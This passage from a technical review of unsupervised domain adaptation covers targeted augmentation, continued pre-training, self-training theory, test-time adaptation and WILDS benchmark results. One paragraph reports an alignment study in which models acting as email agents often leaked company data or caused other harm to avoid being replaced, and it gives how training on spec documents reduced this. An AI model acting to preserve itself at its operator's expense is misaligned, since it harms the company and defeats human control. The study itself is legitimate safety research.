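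In a more direct test, Shen and colleagues removed the pre-training images whose domain was hardest for a classifier to identify, the ones most likely to connect the source and target. Target accuracy was 4 to 16 points lower than after pre-training on random subsets of the same size. The test used only four of the 17 classes in Living-17, chosen because their domains were easy enough to tell apart.

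### Adding links by hand

Generic crops and colour changes may not connect the source to the target. In Connect Later, Qu and Xie add the missing links during fine-tuning. They first pre-train on unlabelled data, which may be broader than the source and target combined, and then fine-tune on labelled source inputs that they have altered to resemble the target. Designing such a targeted augmentation takes three steps:

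1. Identify a property in which the source and target differ, such as the distance of a star.
2. Estimate how that property varies in the target.
3. Change the property in each labelled input to a value typical of the target, leaving the label unchanged.

Their astronomy task uses simulated data, with 7,846 labelled objects and a broader target set of about 3.5 million unlabelled ones. For pre-training, they hide 60% of each object's brightness measurements and train the network to fill them in. For fine-tuning, they use physics to calculate how each labelled object would look if it were further away. They stretch its light curve in time, shift its wavelengths, dim it and add telescope noise, then discard any result too faint for the telescope to detect. The type of object stays the same, so its label remains correct.

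The other two tasks have targets that differ from the source. For wildlife photographs, Qu and Xie paste each animal onto backgrounds from other cameras that have recorded the species. For tumour slides, they vary the colours of the stains, which differ between hospitals. The target scores were:

| Training | Astronomy (accuracy) | Wildlife (macro F1) | Tumours (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch on source labels | 61.3% | 30.4 | 65.2% |
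| Pre-training, then standard fine-tuning | 67.8% | 31.2 | 91.4% |
| Targeted augmentation from scratch | 67.5% | 36.1 | 90.5% |
| Connect Later (both) | 79.9% | 36.9 | 94.9% |

In astronomy, pre-training and targeted augmentation each add about 6 points alone, but together they add almost 19. Qu and Xie show how this can happen by rearranging the links in the ring of eight images so that the labelled pair connects most strongly to the wrong classes. Pre-training alone then gets every target image wrong. Targeted augmentation alone turns the labelled images into one target pair, but it can get the other two pairs wrong. Together they classify everything correctly, because augmentation carries the labels past the misleading links to one target pair, and the pre-trained features carry them on to the other two.

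The astronomy result is good evidence that labels can carry over to inputs in a broad target that the labelled data doesn't cover. It doesn't show how much of the gain came from the unlabelled target data, because Qu and Xie didn't test a model pre-trained only on the labelled objects. They also chose settings for the wildlife and tumour models using labelled validation data from outside the source, which a developer without target labels wouldn't have.

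Qu and Xie attribute the small benefit of pre-training on wildlife to poor connectivity. They estimated w_c at 0.071 and w_b at 0.076, which violates one of Shen and colleagues' two conditions. But the ratio w_d/w_b, which mattered far more in the DomainNet fit, was 1.53 for wildlife and only 1.05 for tumours, where pre-training helped a great deal. A simpler explanation is that the wildlife encoder was pre-trained on ImageNet, whereas the tumour encoder was pre-trained on unlabelled slides, so only the tumour model had seen the right kind of data. With a stronger encoder, CLIP, standard fine-tuning scored 42.8 on wildlife and Connect Later scored 44.2, a much smaller gain from targeted augmentation.

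Targeted augmentations usually require expert knowledge. In *Improving Out-of-Domain Robustness with Targeted Augmentation in Frequency and Pixel Spaces*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) replace that knowledge with a general method that blends each labelled image with another image. They mix the strengths of the two images' spatial frequencies, which carry much of the colour and texture, but keep the labelled image's phases, which preserve its outlines. They then blend in some of the other image's pixels. On wildlife photographs, this raised their estimate of w_d/w_b from 0.33 to 4.16, and the macro F1 score was 3.0 points higher than with other generic methods. The other ratio, w_c/w_b, rose only to 0.59, so the condition whose failure Qu and Xie blamed for the poor result still did not hold.

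There is no equally reliable method for the reward model. A developer could lengthen both responses in a labelled pair, but padded short answers would still differ from contracts, and the extra text might change which response a rater would prefer. The astronomers could create convincing examples of distant objects because they know how distance affects light and that it doesn't change an object's type.

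### Continued pre-training for language models

Hiding words in text can create links, much as cropping images does. For example, "I loved this ___" could come from a review of a shirt or a film. In continued pre-training, the developer trains a pre-trained language model further to predict words in unlabelled target text, then fine-tunes it on the source labels.

Karouzos, Paraskevopoulos and Potamianos (2021), in *UDALM*, keep the word prediction going during fine-tuning, so that the model doesn't lose what it has learned about the target. Their mixed loss is

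L = λ·L_task(source) + (1 − λ)·L_words(target), with λ = n/(n + m),

where n and m are the amounts of labelled source data and unlabelled target data. Each training batch had one group of labelled reviews for every eight groups of unlabelled ones, so λ was 1/9. With a very large log, the weight needs care. If a developer set λ from the sizes of the whole data sets, 10,000 labelled comparisons and a million logged requests would give the labelled task only 1% of the weight.

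Karouzos and colleagues tested BERT on classifying Amazon reviews as positive or negative, using 12 transfers between books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances. Average accuracy was 89.9% for the source-only baseline, 90.8% for continued pre-training and 91.7% for the mixed loss. Adversarial training averaged only 87.7%, even though it started from the model with continued pre-training. The mixed loss removed about 18% of the baseline's errors, which is a worthwhile gain, but the targets were other types of product rather than broader collections of reviews. Continued pre-training has failed to improve results on the text tasks in WILDS.

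### Does it work for generative models?

*How Useful is Continued Pre-Training for Generative Unsupervised Domain Adaptation?* (Uppaal, Li and Hu, 2024) tested models that write their answer as text, such as "Positive", instead of using a separate classification head. Across 40 transfers, it compared continued pre-training with UDapter, which uses MMD to align source and target features. Half the transfers were between types of Amazon product, and half were between genres in the MNLI data set, such as fiction and government reports. In MNLI, the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

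| Training of T5 | Amazon reviews | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| UDapter | 89.0% | 70.2% |
| Continued pre-training | 89.3% | 74.1% |
| Oracle with source and target labels | 92.7% | 78.1% |

Continued pre-training also gave results that varied less between runs. On one transfer, from clothing reviews to film reviews, GPT-2 reached 75.8% with continued pre-training and 66.0% with UDapter, and the gap between the methods was wider for 3-billion-parameter models than for the small T5.

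These comparisons don't show whether the target text itself helped, since any extra training on word prediction might have had the same effect. Uppaal and colleagues tested this on the same transfer from clothing to films. After continued pre-training on clothing reviews alone, T5 classified 76.5% of film reviews correctly. After film reviews alone it reached 82.3%, and after both, 83.3%. Accuracy on clothing reviews stayed near 93% in all three cases. Adding unlabelled film reviews to the clothing reviews thus raised accuracy on films by almost seven points, although this result comes from a single transfer and a fairly small model.

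Their explanation is that predicting words can teach part of the task. To fill the gap in "I really ___ the movie, it was a fascinating watch", a model has to use the word "fascinating" to work out that the missing word is positive. To test this, they identified the words most closely associated with a label, using pointwise mutual information:

PMI(word, class) = log [p(word, class) / (p(word)·p(class))].

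They then gave the model only a few labelled examples, so it had to learn most of the task from word prediction. Hiding informative words during pre-training gave higher accuracy than hiding uninformative ones, on both source and target. On the target, hiding words at random worked best. Uppaal and colleagues suggest that this is because the informative words differ between domains and fine-tuning biases the model towards those of the source. Hiding too many words at once sharply reduced target accuracy but barely affected source accuracy.

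This explanation also suggests that pre-training may help less when the text doesn't reveal the label. Reviews are full of words that show the writer's opinion, but contracts rarely include comments on how well they are drafted. Learning to predict the words in contracts would teach a reward model about contracts, but not necessarily which of two drafts a rater would prefer. Uppaal and colleagues tested only sentence classification and left more complex tasks to future work.

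*MixedPEFT* (Rawhani, Karaboğa and colleagues, 2026) combines the mixed loss with parameter-efficient fine-tuning. It adds LoRA and another set of small trainable modules to BERT, and trains about 7% as many parameters as BERT contains. Across 20 transfers between MNLI genres, its average macro F1 score was 76.4, compared with 75.0 for UDapter, 75.1 for DANN with full fine-tuning, and 79.0 for an oracle trained on target labels. The same group's earlier method, which used the same modules but stopped word prediction before fine-tuning, scored 75.4, so the mixed loss appears to add about one point, much as it did in UDALM. The paper reports no source-only baseline, so it is unclear how much any of these methods gained from adaptation. Each target genre also differs from the source genre rather than being broader than it.

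### Writing documents that explain the labels

Some kinds of unlabelled text can show which of several rules the labels were meant to teach, although unlabelled target inputs can't. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (Anthropic, May 2026), Li, Wichers and colleagues train a language model on synthetic documents that discuss its model spec, a statement of how the model should behave and why. They do this after pre-training and before fine-tuning the model on examples of that behaviour.

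Li and colleagues ran a small demonstration with fine-tuning examples that express preferences between cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie. These preferences could reflect a liking for affordable things or for American ones. They trained one Llama 3.1 8B model on documents that gave the first explanation and another on documents that gave the second, then fine-tuned both on the same examples. The first model then preferred affordable options in art, transport and fashion, while the second gave more pro-American answers to political questions.

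The cheese examples act as source labels that fit two rules, and the documents determine which rule the model extends to new subjects. The documents are written for this purpose rather than sampled from the target domain, so this is not UDA. They contain information about the correct answers, which a log of user requests would lack. A reward-model developer could similarly write documents about contract quality, but only if someone already knew what makes a contract good.

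Li and colleagues also tested the method on a more serious problem. The fine-tuning examples were short conversations, but in the test the model worked as a company's email agent. It discovered that it might be replaced and could prevent this by causing harm, such as by leaking company data. Training on the documents and then fine-tuning reduced the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B. Without the documents, fine-tuning on conversations that included written reasoning left the rates at 48% and 14%.

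The documents also reduced the amount of fine-tuning data needed for a given result by a factor of 10 to 60, depending on the model and the type of examples. The advantage may not last when fine-tuning data is plentiful. With up to 80,000 examples that included reasoning, fine-tuning alone matched fine-tuning with the documents on Qwen3-32B, and both brought harmful actions close to zero. Li and colleagues conclude that they need harder tests to tell whether the documents still help at that scale.

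## When does training on a model's own labels help, and when does it spread errors?

Pre-training on unlabelled data can extend labels to new inputs indirectly, through the features the model learns. Self-training does this directly by having the model label the target inputs and then training it on those labels. It helps when the model's mistakes are scattered among correct labels for similar inputs. If the model mislabels most of a group of similar inputs, self-training tends to make it mislabel the rest too.

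### The self-training loop

Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, describe a simple version for images. Each training step mixes 64 labelled images with 448 unlabelled ones:

1. Train on the labelled images in the usual way.
2. Flip or slightly shift each unlabelled image, and compute the model's class probabilities.
3. If the highest probability is at least 0.95, keep that class as a pseudo-label. Otherwise, skip the image in this step.
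4. Distort the same image heavily, and train the model to give the distorted copy the same pseudo-label.
5. Repeat with the updated model.

For an unlabelled image u, the loss is

ℓ(u) = 1[max q ≥ 0.95] · H(q̂, p(strongly distorted u)),

where q is the model's prediction for the slightly altered copy, q̂ is its most probable class and H is the cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. The model is confident about few images early in training and about more of them later, so it tends to learn from easy images first.

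The distorted copies matter a great deal. With 250 labels on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, FixMatch had an error rate of 5.1%, compared with 49.8% for plain pseudo-labelling, which omits the distorted copies. However, these results are for semi-supervised learning with no shift, so s is 1.

### Entropy minimisation as a softer version

Entropy minimisation has a similar effect without assigning explicit labels. The entropy of a prediction is

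H(p) = −Σ p_k·log p_k,

where p_k is the probability of class k. It is zero when the model is certain and highest when all classes are equally likely. Lowering it on unlabelled inputs therefore makes the model more confident in the class it already favours.

With two classes, let z be the first class's score minus the second's, so that the first class has probability p = σ(z). The gradient of the entropy with respect to z is then −z·p·(1 − p). Minimising entropy therefore gives no update at 50% confidence, the largest update at about 82%, and almost none near 100%. With a hard pseudo-label, the gradient has magnitude 1 − p, where p is now the probability of the chosen class. The least certain predictions therefore get the largest updates, which is one reason to use a confidence threshold. Neither update depends on whether the favoured class is correct.

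### How agreement can lower accuracy

Suppose the reward model's target consists of three equally common groups of comparisons: short answers, emails and contracts. Its pseudo-labels are right for 100% of the short answers, 90% of the emails and 40% of the contracts. If training makes each group agree with its own majority, the results are:

| Group | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
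| Short answers | 100% | 100% |
| Emails | 90% | 100% |
| Contracts | 40% | 0% |
| Average | 76.7% | 66.7% |

Accuracy rises by 10 points on the emails and falls by 40 on the contracts, so average accuracy improves only if emails are more than four times as common as contracts. A confidence threshold helps only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. If the threshold removes half of the correct contract labels and half of the incorrect ones, most of the remaining contract labels are still incorrect.

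When there are more than two classes, such a group can start with 40% of its labels correct and still end up entirely correct, because the wrong labels may be split among so many classes that the right one is still the most common. A preference has only two possible answers, so if fewer than half of the labels are correct, the majority label is wrong.

### What expansion guarantees

Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, give conditions under which self-training corrects mistakes. They call two inputs neighbours if augmented copies of them can be the same or nearly the same. Expansion means that every small set V of inputs from one class has a neighbourhood N(V) several times its size:

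P_i(N(V)) ≥ min(c·P_i(V), 1), whenever P_i(V) ≤ a.

P_i(V) is the share of class i that lies in V, c is the expansion factor, and μ is an upper bound on how often augmentation can change the true label.

Suppose the model mislabels 10% of a class, and V is a set of those mistakes making up 5% of the class. With c = 6, the neighbourhood of V covers at least 30% of the class, so correctly labelled neighbours make up at least 20% of the class. If a new model gives neighbours the same label, repeating the mistakes on V means contradicting the correct pseudo-labels on that 20%, while correcting them means contradicting the wrong pseudo-labels on only 5%. Fitting the pseudo-labels as closely as possible therefore favours correcting the mistakes.

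Wei and colleagues' bound on the error after training is

ε_new ≤ 2/(c − 1)·ε_pseudo + 2c/(c − 1)·μ,

where ε_pseudo is the error rate of the pseudo-labels. With 10% of each class mislabelled, c = 6 and μ = 0.1%, the new error is at most 4% + 0.24%, or 4.24%. The theorem requires that the pseudo-labels are wrong on less than a third of every class, and that sets up to the size of the mislabelled part expand by a factor of more than 3. The c in the bound also can't exceed one divided by the largest mislabelled fraction of any class.

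This last limit weakens the guarantee for a broad target. The reward model with s = 0.1 has a target error of 27.2%. If its mistakes are spread evenly over the two classes, c is at most about 3.7, so the bound is at least 20.3%, however well connected the target is.

The theorem doesn't apply to the example with three groups. Swapping the two responses in a comparison turns one class into the other, so each class contains all three groups. The model mislabels 23% of each class, which is below the limit of a third. But if contracts have no neighbours among the emails and short answers, a set of contracts that makes up 23% of its class has a neighbourhood of at most 33% of the class, so the expansion factor is at most about 1.4.

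Expansion is a property of the whole distribution, not of the training sample, in which two real images are rarely close enough to be neighbours. Wei and colleagues therefore looked for it using an image generator, which can produce any number of pictures. They found that typical misclassified images had correctly classified neighbours. This makes the expansion assumption plausible for pictures of familiar objects, but is little evidence that it holds for comparisons of contracts.

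### Label propagation from the source

The bound above assumes that the pseudo-labels are already mostly right on the target. *A Theory of Label Propagation for Subpopulation Shift* (Cai, Gao and colleagues, 2021) drops this assumption. Its starting model, the teacher, can be wrong on every target input, provided that it is informative on the source. The paper divides the data into groups, each with a single correct label, and assumes that augmentations connect the source and target inputs within a group. The new model must give neighbouring inputs the same label almost everywhere and, subject to that, agree with the teacher as often as possible on the source. Correct labels then spread from the source part of each group to the rest.

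They call the case of a broad target "domain expansion", and their general theorem gives

ε_T ≤ max((c + 1)/(c − 1), 3)·4κrμ/γ.

- γ is the teacher's margin, which is how much more often it gives the right label than any wrong one in each source group.
- r is the largest ratio between a group's share of the target and its share of the source.
- κ measures how concentrated the source is within each group.

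Suppose the groups are equally common in the source and target, and a tenth of each group resembles the labelled data. Then r = 1 and κ = 10. With two labels, a teacher that is right on 98% of each source group has γ = 0.96. If c is at least 2 and μ is 0.01%, the target error is at most 1.25%. If μ is 0.1%, the bound rises to 12.5%, so for a broad target the bound stays low only if augmentations very rarely change the label.

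The guarantee also requires every target group to contain some labelled source inputs. If a group makes up 0.1% of the source and 90% of the target, r is 900 and the bound is useless unless μ is tiny. If a group has no source inputs, as may be true of the contracts, r is infinite and there is no guarantee.

Cai and colleagues tested FixMatch on Entity-30, one of the collections used earlier to test contrastive pre-training. All the models started from the same features, which had been learned without labels:

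| Training | Source accuracy | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Source labels only | 91.9% | 56.7% |
| DANN | 92.8% | 61.0% |
| MDD, another alignment method | 92.7% | 64.0% |
| FixMatch | 90.9% | 72.6% |

This is a large gain from a fair starting point, though the target doesn't contain the source. On Office-31 and Office-Home, two older collections where source and target differ mainly in style, adding FixMatch to MDD raised average accuracy by only 0.7 and 1.6 points.

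### Moving outward in small steps

A model that fails on distant inputs may still label slightly unfamiliar ones correctly. In gradual self-training, the developer arranges unlabelled data in an order that leads from the source to the target. The model labels the nearest set, a new model trains on those labels, and the new model labels the next set. *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2022) writes each step as

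h_t = the model f that minimises the average of ℓ(f(x), h_{t−1}(x)) over the inputs x in set t,

where h₀ is the model trained on source labels.

*Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Kumar, Ma and Liang, 2020) tested this on two image tasks. In the first, a model trained on labelled handwritten digits rotated by at most 5° had to recognise digits rotated by about 60°. In the second, a model trained on labelled American school portraits from 1905 to 1935 had to classify the gender of students in portraits from 1969 to 1973. Unlabelled images covered the angles and years in between.

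| Training | Rotated digits | Portraits |
|---|---|---|
| Source labels only | 31.9% | 75.3% |
| Self-training on the target | 33.0% | 76.9% |
| Self-training on all unlabelled images together | 38.0% | 78.9% |
| Gradual self-training | 87.9% | 83.8% |

The third row is the closest to an ordinary log of user requests, which contains easy, intermediate and difficult inputs in no useful order. For the digits, using the intermediate images without their order raised accuracy by about six points over the source-only baseline, while using them in order raised it by 56. Each round of self-training discarded the 10% of images the model was least confident about, but direct self-training on the target still performed poorly.

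Gradual self-training needs steps that change individual inputs by small amounts. In another test, Kumar and colleagues replaced the intermediate angles with mixtures of nearly upright digits and digits rotated by about 60°, and increased the rotated share from 5% to 100% over 20 steps. Gradual self-training reached only 33.5% accuracy, about the same as direct self-training. Lowering s a little at a time for a broad target creates the same kind of shift. The mixture changes slowly, but every uncovered input is as far from the source as before.

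Two details of the training were also essential. With the model's own probabilities as labels, a model can minimise the loss without changing, because its predictions already match them. In a related test on the rotated digits, gradual self-training reached 83.8% with hard labels and regularisation, 44.1% with soft labels and 45.8% without regularisation. (Regularisation discourages a model from fitting its labels too closely.)

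Errors can build up from step to step. For linear classifiers, Kumar and colleagues proved that after T steps the loss is at most β^(T+1) times the initial loss, plus a term that shrinks with more unlabelled data. The factor β is 2/(1 − ρR), where ρ is the furthest any input has to move in one step and 1/R is the margin the classifier is trained to keep around its boundary. Since β is at least 2, an initial loss of 1% gives a bound of at least 64% after five steps. They also constructed a case in which the loss doubles every two steps, so exponential growth can occur. *Gradual Domain Adaptation for Graph Learning* (2025) cites later work that reduced the bound's dependence on the number of steps from exponential to linear.

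Recent methods do better on the same kind of test. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Domain Trajectories with Flow Matching for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, learn a smooth path for the features from each set to the next. They report 97.0% on rotated digits and 87.6% on portraits, compared with 83.8% and 82.6% for gradual self-training. But their method also receives the intermediate sets already in order. *Zero Shot Domain Adaptive Semantic Segmentation by Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) notes that such data is often unavailable, and *Transfer learning via interpolating structures* (2026) describes generating intermediate examples when there are too few real ones.

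Sorting the reward model's log by length would create a useful order only if answers of similar length needed similar judgement, but a short proof may be much harder to judge than a long email.

### Unlabelled data with unknown classes

A standard classifier must assign every image to one of the classes it knows. If an unlabelled image belongs to none of them, any pseudo-label for it is wrong, and training the model to agree across distorted copies of the image makes it more confident in that wrong label. If 20% of the target data belongs to new classes, the model can be at most 80% accurate, however well self-training works on the rest.

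Self-training can still work well on the known classes when some of the unlabelled images are unfamiliar. STL-10 is an image collection with ten labelled classes, and its unlabelled images also include other kinds of animal and vehicle. With 1,000 labels, Sohn and colleagues report an error rate of 28.0% for plain pseudo-labelling, and of 5.2% or 8.0% for FixMatch, depending on how FixMatch distorts the images. However, the test images all belong to the ten known classes, and the comparison doesn't include FixMatch trained without the unfamiliar images, so it doesn't show how much harm they did.

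Open-set methods try to reject images from unknown classes before training on them, but when preferences depend on a new criterion, a reward model has no unknown class to reject. If the model judges programs by politeness, self-training will strengthen that rule.

### Collapse in test-time adaptation

According to *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026), entropy minimisation has become the dominant approach to test-time adaptation, which updates a model as unlabelled inputs arrive. It can fail because a model that gives every input the same class with complete confidence has zero entropy. *ZeroSiam* (2025) identifies two shortcuts that lead to this failure. The model can make all its scores larger, raising its confidence without changing its answers, or it can shift all its predictions towards one dominant class.

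Early gains in accuracy can be followed by collapse. In *RDumb* (2023), entropy minimisation first improved accuracy and then made it collapse, even for a linear model with two input features. The usual remedy is to skip inputs the model is uncertain about, as *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) does by selecting those with low-entropy predictions. This can't remove confident mistakes. Besides noisy inputs, *REALM* (2023) lists high learning rates and mixed distribution shifts as causes of collapse, and a broad target usually contains many kinds of shift at once.

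Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, tested adaptation over long streams of images whose corruption, such as noise or blur, changes gradually. These results are for a vision transformer and for ETA, an entropy-minimisation method that skips uncertain images:

| Method | Easy stream | Medium stream | Hard stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 54.9% | 41.7% | 14.8% |
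| ETA | 45.1% | 33.7% | 1.2% |
| ETA with resets at fixed intervals | 60.0% | 50.5% | 23.3% |
| ETA with resets when predictions become concentrated | 60.6% | 51.6% | 24.5% |

ETA alone made the model worse on all three streams. Lim and colleagues compared 13 existing methods and combinations. With an older network, seven of them did worse on the hard stream than no adaptation.

A full reset restores the original weights, which removes the accumulated errors but also anything useful the model has learned. Lim and colleagues therefore reset only when the predictions are concentrated on unusually few classes, and start with the layers nearest the output, where corruption from wrong labels tends to begin. This guards against collapse into a few classes, but it might not detect the mistake in the contracts example, where the model could be wrong about every contract while choosing the first and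 second response equally often.

The order of the inputs can determine whether adaptation helps. Many image networks rescale their features by the average and spread of each batch, and a simple form of adaptation recalculates these statistics on target images. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined this with averaging the predictions for each image and its mirror image, and accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images rose from 57.5% to 79.7%.

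They then applied the same procedure to a model trained on photographs and used on other styles of image too, such as cartoons and sketches. It worked well when the classes were mixed, but when the images arrived grouped by class, accuracy was 22.6%, compared with 50.9% for the unchanged model. This is probably because subtracting the average of a batch of dog images also removes much of what distinguishes dogs from other classes.

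Zhang and colleagues' remedy uses a few target labels to choose between the adapted and unchanged model's predictions for each batch, which raised accuracy to 51.3%. This prevented nearly all the harm from adaptation but gave almost no gain over the unchanged model. Because the method needs target labels, it isn't unsupervised domain adaptation (UDA).

### Pseudo-labels from a model that already knows the target

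Source-free adaptation is similar to test-time adaptation, but the developer usually has the whole unlabelled target set from the start. Only the trained model is available, because the source data may be private or too large to share. The model's pseudo-labels carry over any bias it learned from the source data. Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Source-Free Domain Adaptation with Vision-Language Prior*, rely less on these pseudo-labels by also taking labels from a large vision-language model such as CLIP. They first tune CLIP's prompts so that its predictions share as much information as possible with the target model's, then train the target model on the combined predictions.

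Li, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *COSMO*, also combine the two models, but give more weight to whichever is more confident about a particular image. The combined probability of class k is proportional to

p_source(k)^w · p_CLIP(k)^(1 − w),

where w depends on how far each model's entropy is below its maximum. With two classes, suppose the source model gives the first class 60% and CLIP gives it 10%. The source model's weight is then only about 0.05, and the combined prediction gives the first class 11%. The target model and CLIP's prompts both train on such combined predictions, which Li and colleagues update as the two models improve. They point out that confidence isn't a calibrated measure of correctness, so a confidently wrong CLIP can still overrule a hesitant but correct source model.

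Their comparison shows how much CLIP contributes before any adaptation. It covers Office-Home and VisDA-C, which tests transfer from synthetic to real images:

| Method | Office-Home | VisDA-C |
|---|---|---|
| Source model | 59.3% | 49.0% |
| SHOT, self-training without CLIP | 71.9% | 82.7% |
| Best result without CLIP | 73.5% | 88.0% |
| CLIP with no adaptation | 79.1% | 87.3% |
| COSMO with the same CLIP | 86.4% | 91.4% |

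On Office-Home, COSMO scores 27.1 points higher than the source model, but CLIP alone accounts for 19.8 of those points, so the remaining 7.3 better measure what COSMO adds. On VisDA-C, the best method without CLIP slightly outperforms CLIP, so a strong teacher isn't always necessary. In all these tests, the source and target have the same classes, and the target data never includes the source data.

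CLIP can help with the uncovered inputs because it learned about similar images from captions. It supplies information that neither the source labels nor the unlabelled target images contain, so its success doesn't conflict with the impossibility results. Similarly, a model that could already judge long contracts could provide pseudo-labelled preferences for a reward model. A weak supervisor that couldn't judge them, or a majority vote among a model's own answers, might reproduce the errors it was meant to correct.

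## What did the large comparative tests find?

Most of the evidence for any adaptation method comes from the researchers who proposed it, and they also chose the data sets, the competing methods and the tuning. The gains are much smaller in large comparative tests, which run many methods under one set of rules. On the real-world shifts of WILDS 2.0, most methods did worse than training on the source labels alone.

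### Eight data sets under one protocol

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021), in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of the ten WILDS data sets and compared seven methods with source-only training. Two of the methods, DANN and CORAL, align source and target features. CORAL does this by penalising differences between their means and covariances. Three use pseudo-labels: plain pseudo-labelling, FixMatch and Noisy Student. Noisy Student finishes training a teacher before using it to label data, then trains a new model with those labels. The other two pre-train on the unlabelled data: SwAV, a contrastive method, for images, and hidden-word prediction for text.

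On each data set, every method used the same type of network, the same labels and the same test set. Sagawa and colleagues tried ten random settings per method and picked the best one using a labelled validation set from a third group of domains, such as 32 further cameras. They gave the methods that use unlabelled data about twice as much computing as the baseline. They didn't tune the pre-training stage because that would have taken too much computing.

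The table gives scores on the target. The last column gives the scores of an oracle, trained with the true labels of the "unlabelled" examples restored. A dash means there is no result.

| Data set and measure | Source only | CORAL | DANN | Pseudo-labels | FixMatch | Noisy Student | Pre-training | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife photographs (macro F1) | 32.2 | 27.9 | 31.9 | 30.3 | 31.0 | 32.1 | 29.0 | 44.0 |
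| Land use from satellites (accuracy in the worst region) | 34.8 | 34.1 | 34.6 | 33.7 | 32.1 | 37.8 | 36.3 | 58.7 |
| Tumour slides (accuracy) | 82.0 | 77.9 | 68.4 | 67.7 | 71.0 | 86.7 | 91.4 | – |
| Wealth from satellites (correlation) | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.33 | – | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.45 | – |
| Wheat heads in fields (detection accuracy) | 50.5 | – | – | 42.7 | – | 49.3 | – | – |
| Molecules (average precision) | 28.3 | 26.6 | 20.4 | 19.7 | – | 27.5 | – | – |
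| Online comments (accuracy on the worst group) | 66.6 | – | – | 66.9 | – | – | 65.7 | 69.4 |
| Product reviews (accuracy for the 10th-percentile reviewer) | 54.2 | 53.3 | 53.3 | 52.3 | – | – | 53.9 | 56.4 |

An adaptation method scored higher than source-only training in only five of the 35 comparisons. Four of these gains came from Noisy Student and SwAV, which both improved results on tumour slides and land use. The fifth was a gain of 0.3 points on online comments, where the standard deviation between runs was 2.6.

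The clear gains also have caveats. The network for tumour slides started from random weights, so part of SwAV's 9.4-point gain may come from having any pre-training at all. Randomly distorting the labelled slides, which needs no unlabelled data, had already raised source-only accuracy from 70.8% to 82.0%. On land use, Noisy Student gained 3.0 points, about 13% of the 23.9-point gap between the baseline and the oracle.

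Sagawa and colleagues checked their code on a standard test, from photographs to sketches in DomainNet. There, FixMatch raised accuracy from 35.9% to 50.2%, DANN reached 39.4% and SwAV 38.2%, and only CORAL did worse than the baseline. The methods therefore worked on the kind of shift that researchers usually test. (Following earlier papers, this check used target labels to choose the settings, which probably flatters the methods a little.)

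One reason for the difference is that the most successful methods depend on distorting an input without changing its label. There are well-tested ways to do this for photographs but not for text or molecules, and cropping a picture of a wheat field can remove the plants the model has to find. These limits can't explain the failures on wildlife photographs, though, or why FixMatch lowered accuracy on tumour slides while Noisy Student raised it with similar distortions. Sagawa and colleagues suspect that FixMatch does worse because it updates its pseudo-labels in every batch from the start of training, when the model is still poor.

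### Many more cameras and reviewers

Two of the data sets seem close to the problem of a broad target. The wildlife collection has labelled data from 323 cameras and unlabelled data from another 3,215. The product review collection has labelled data from 3,920 reviewers and unlabelled data from another 21,694. The labelled totals include the validation and test sets, so the gap is wider in training, where the labels come from 243 cameras and 1,252 reviewers.

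However, for the product review experiments, Sagawa and colleagues used unlabelled reviews by the 1,334 test reviewers rather than by the extra reviewers, so the results don't show whether broader unlabelled data helps. There was also little room for improvement, since the oracle scored only 2.2 points above the baseline. The reviewers in every group come from the same distribution, and the score depends on the reviewers on whom the model performs worst.

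Hidden-word prediction lowered the score on reviews by 0.3 points, within the variation between runs. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that the language model's original training text already resembled online reviews and comments, so more text of that kind added little. Earlier successes had come from adapting models to new subjects, such as biomedical papers. The test on online comments included an extra pool of 1.55 million unlabelled comments, but 92% of these were posted on the same articles as the labelled ones.

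The wildlife experiment did use the broader pool, which had 819,120 photographs from 13 times as many cameras as the labelled training data. None of the six methods beat source-only training. The pool's breadth is unlikely to be the reason, because the oracle, which trained on the same photographs with their labels, scored 11.8 points higher than the baseline. The photographs from the extra cameras therefore contained much useful information about new places, but the methods failed to extract it without labels.

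The type of breadth also matters. According to Sagawa and colleagues, the labelled and unlabelled cameras have very similar overall distributions, although individual cameras differ in background, lighting and species. The unlabelled pool adds more places of the same general kind, whereas a reward model's log adds new kinds of text, such as contracts and proofs, to labelled data made up of short answers. The 48 test cameras belong to neither group, so the test also measures performance on new domains, rather than on a target that includes the source domains.

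In *Okapi*, Bartlett, Romiti and colleagues (2022) used a newer type of network, ConvNeXt, on the same wildlife photographs. Their own method, also called Okapi, pairs each photograph with the most similar ones from other cameras, discards doubtful pairs and trains the network to produce similar features for the two photographs in each remaining pair.

| Method | ResNet-50 (Sagawa and colleagues) | ConvNeXt (Bartlett and colleagues) |
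|---|---|---|
| Source only | 32.2 | 33.3 |
| FixMatch | 31.0 | 35.2 |
| Okapi | – | 36.1 |

With the same extra cameras, FixMatch went from 1.2 points below the baseline to 1.9 above it. A better network probably gives better pseudo-labels, although Bartlett and colleagues didn't measure this. A newer network isn't strictly necessary, however. ICON, the method from *Make the U in UDA Matter* (2023), scored 34.5 with ResNet-50. It groups the unlabelled photographs into clusters and trains the classifier to agree with both the clusters and the source labels.

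Better augmentation can raise scores as much as unlabelled photographs from extra cameras. Qu and Xie's pasted backgrounds gave a score of 36.1, the same as Okapi's, without any unlabelled photographs. The tie is partly a coincidence because the networks differ, but a gain of this size doesn't require 819,120 more images.

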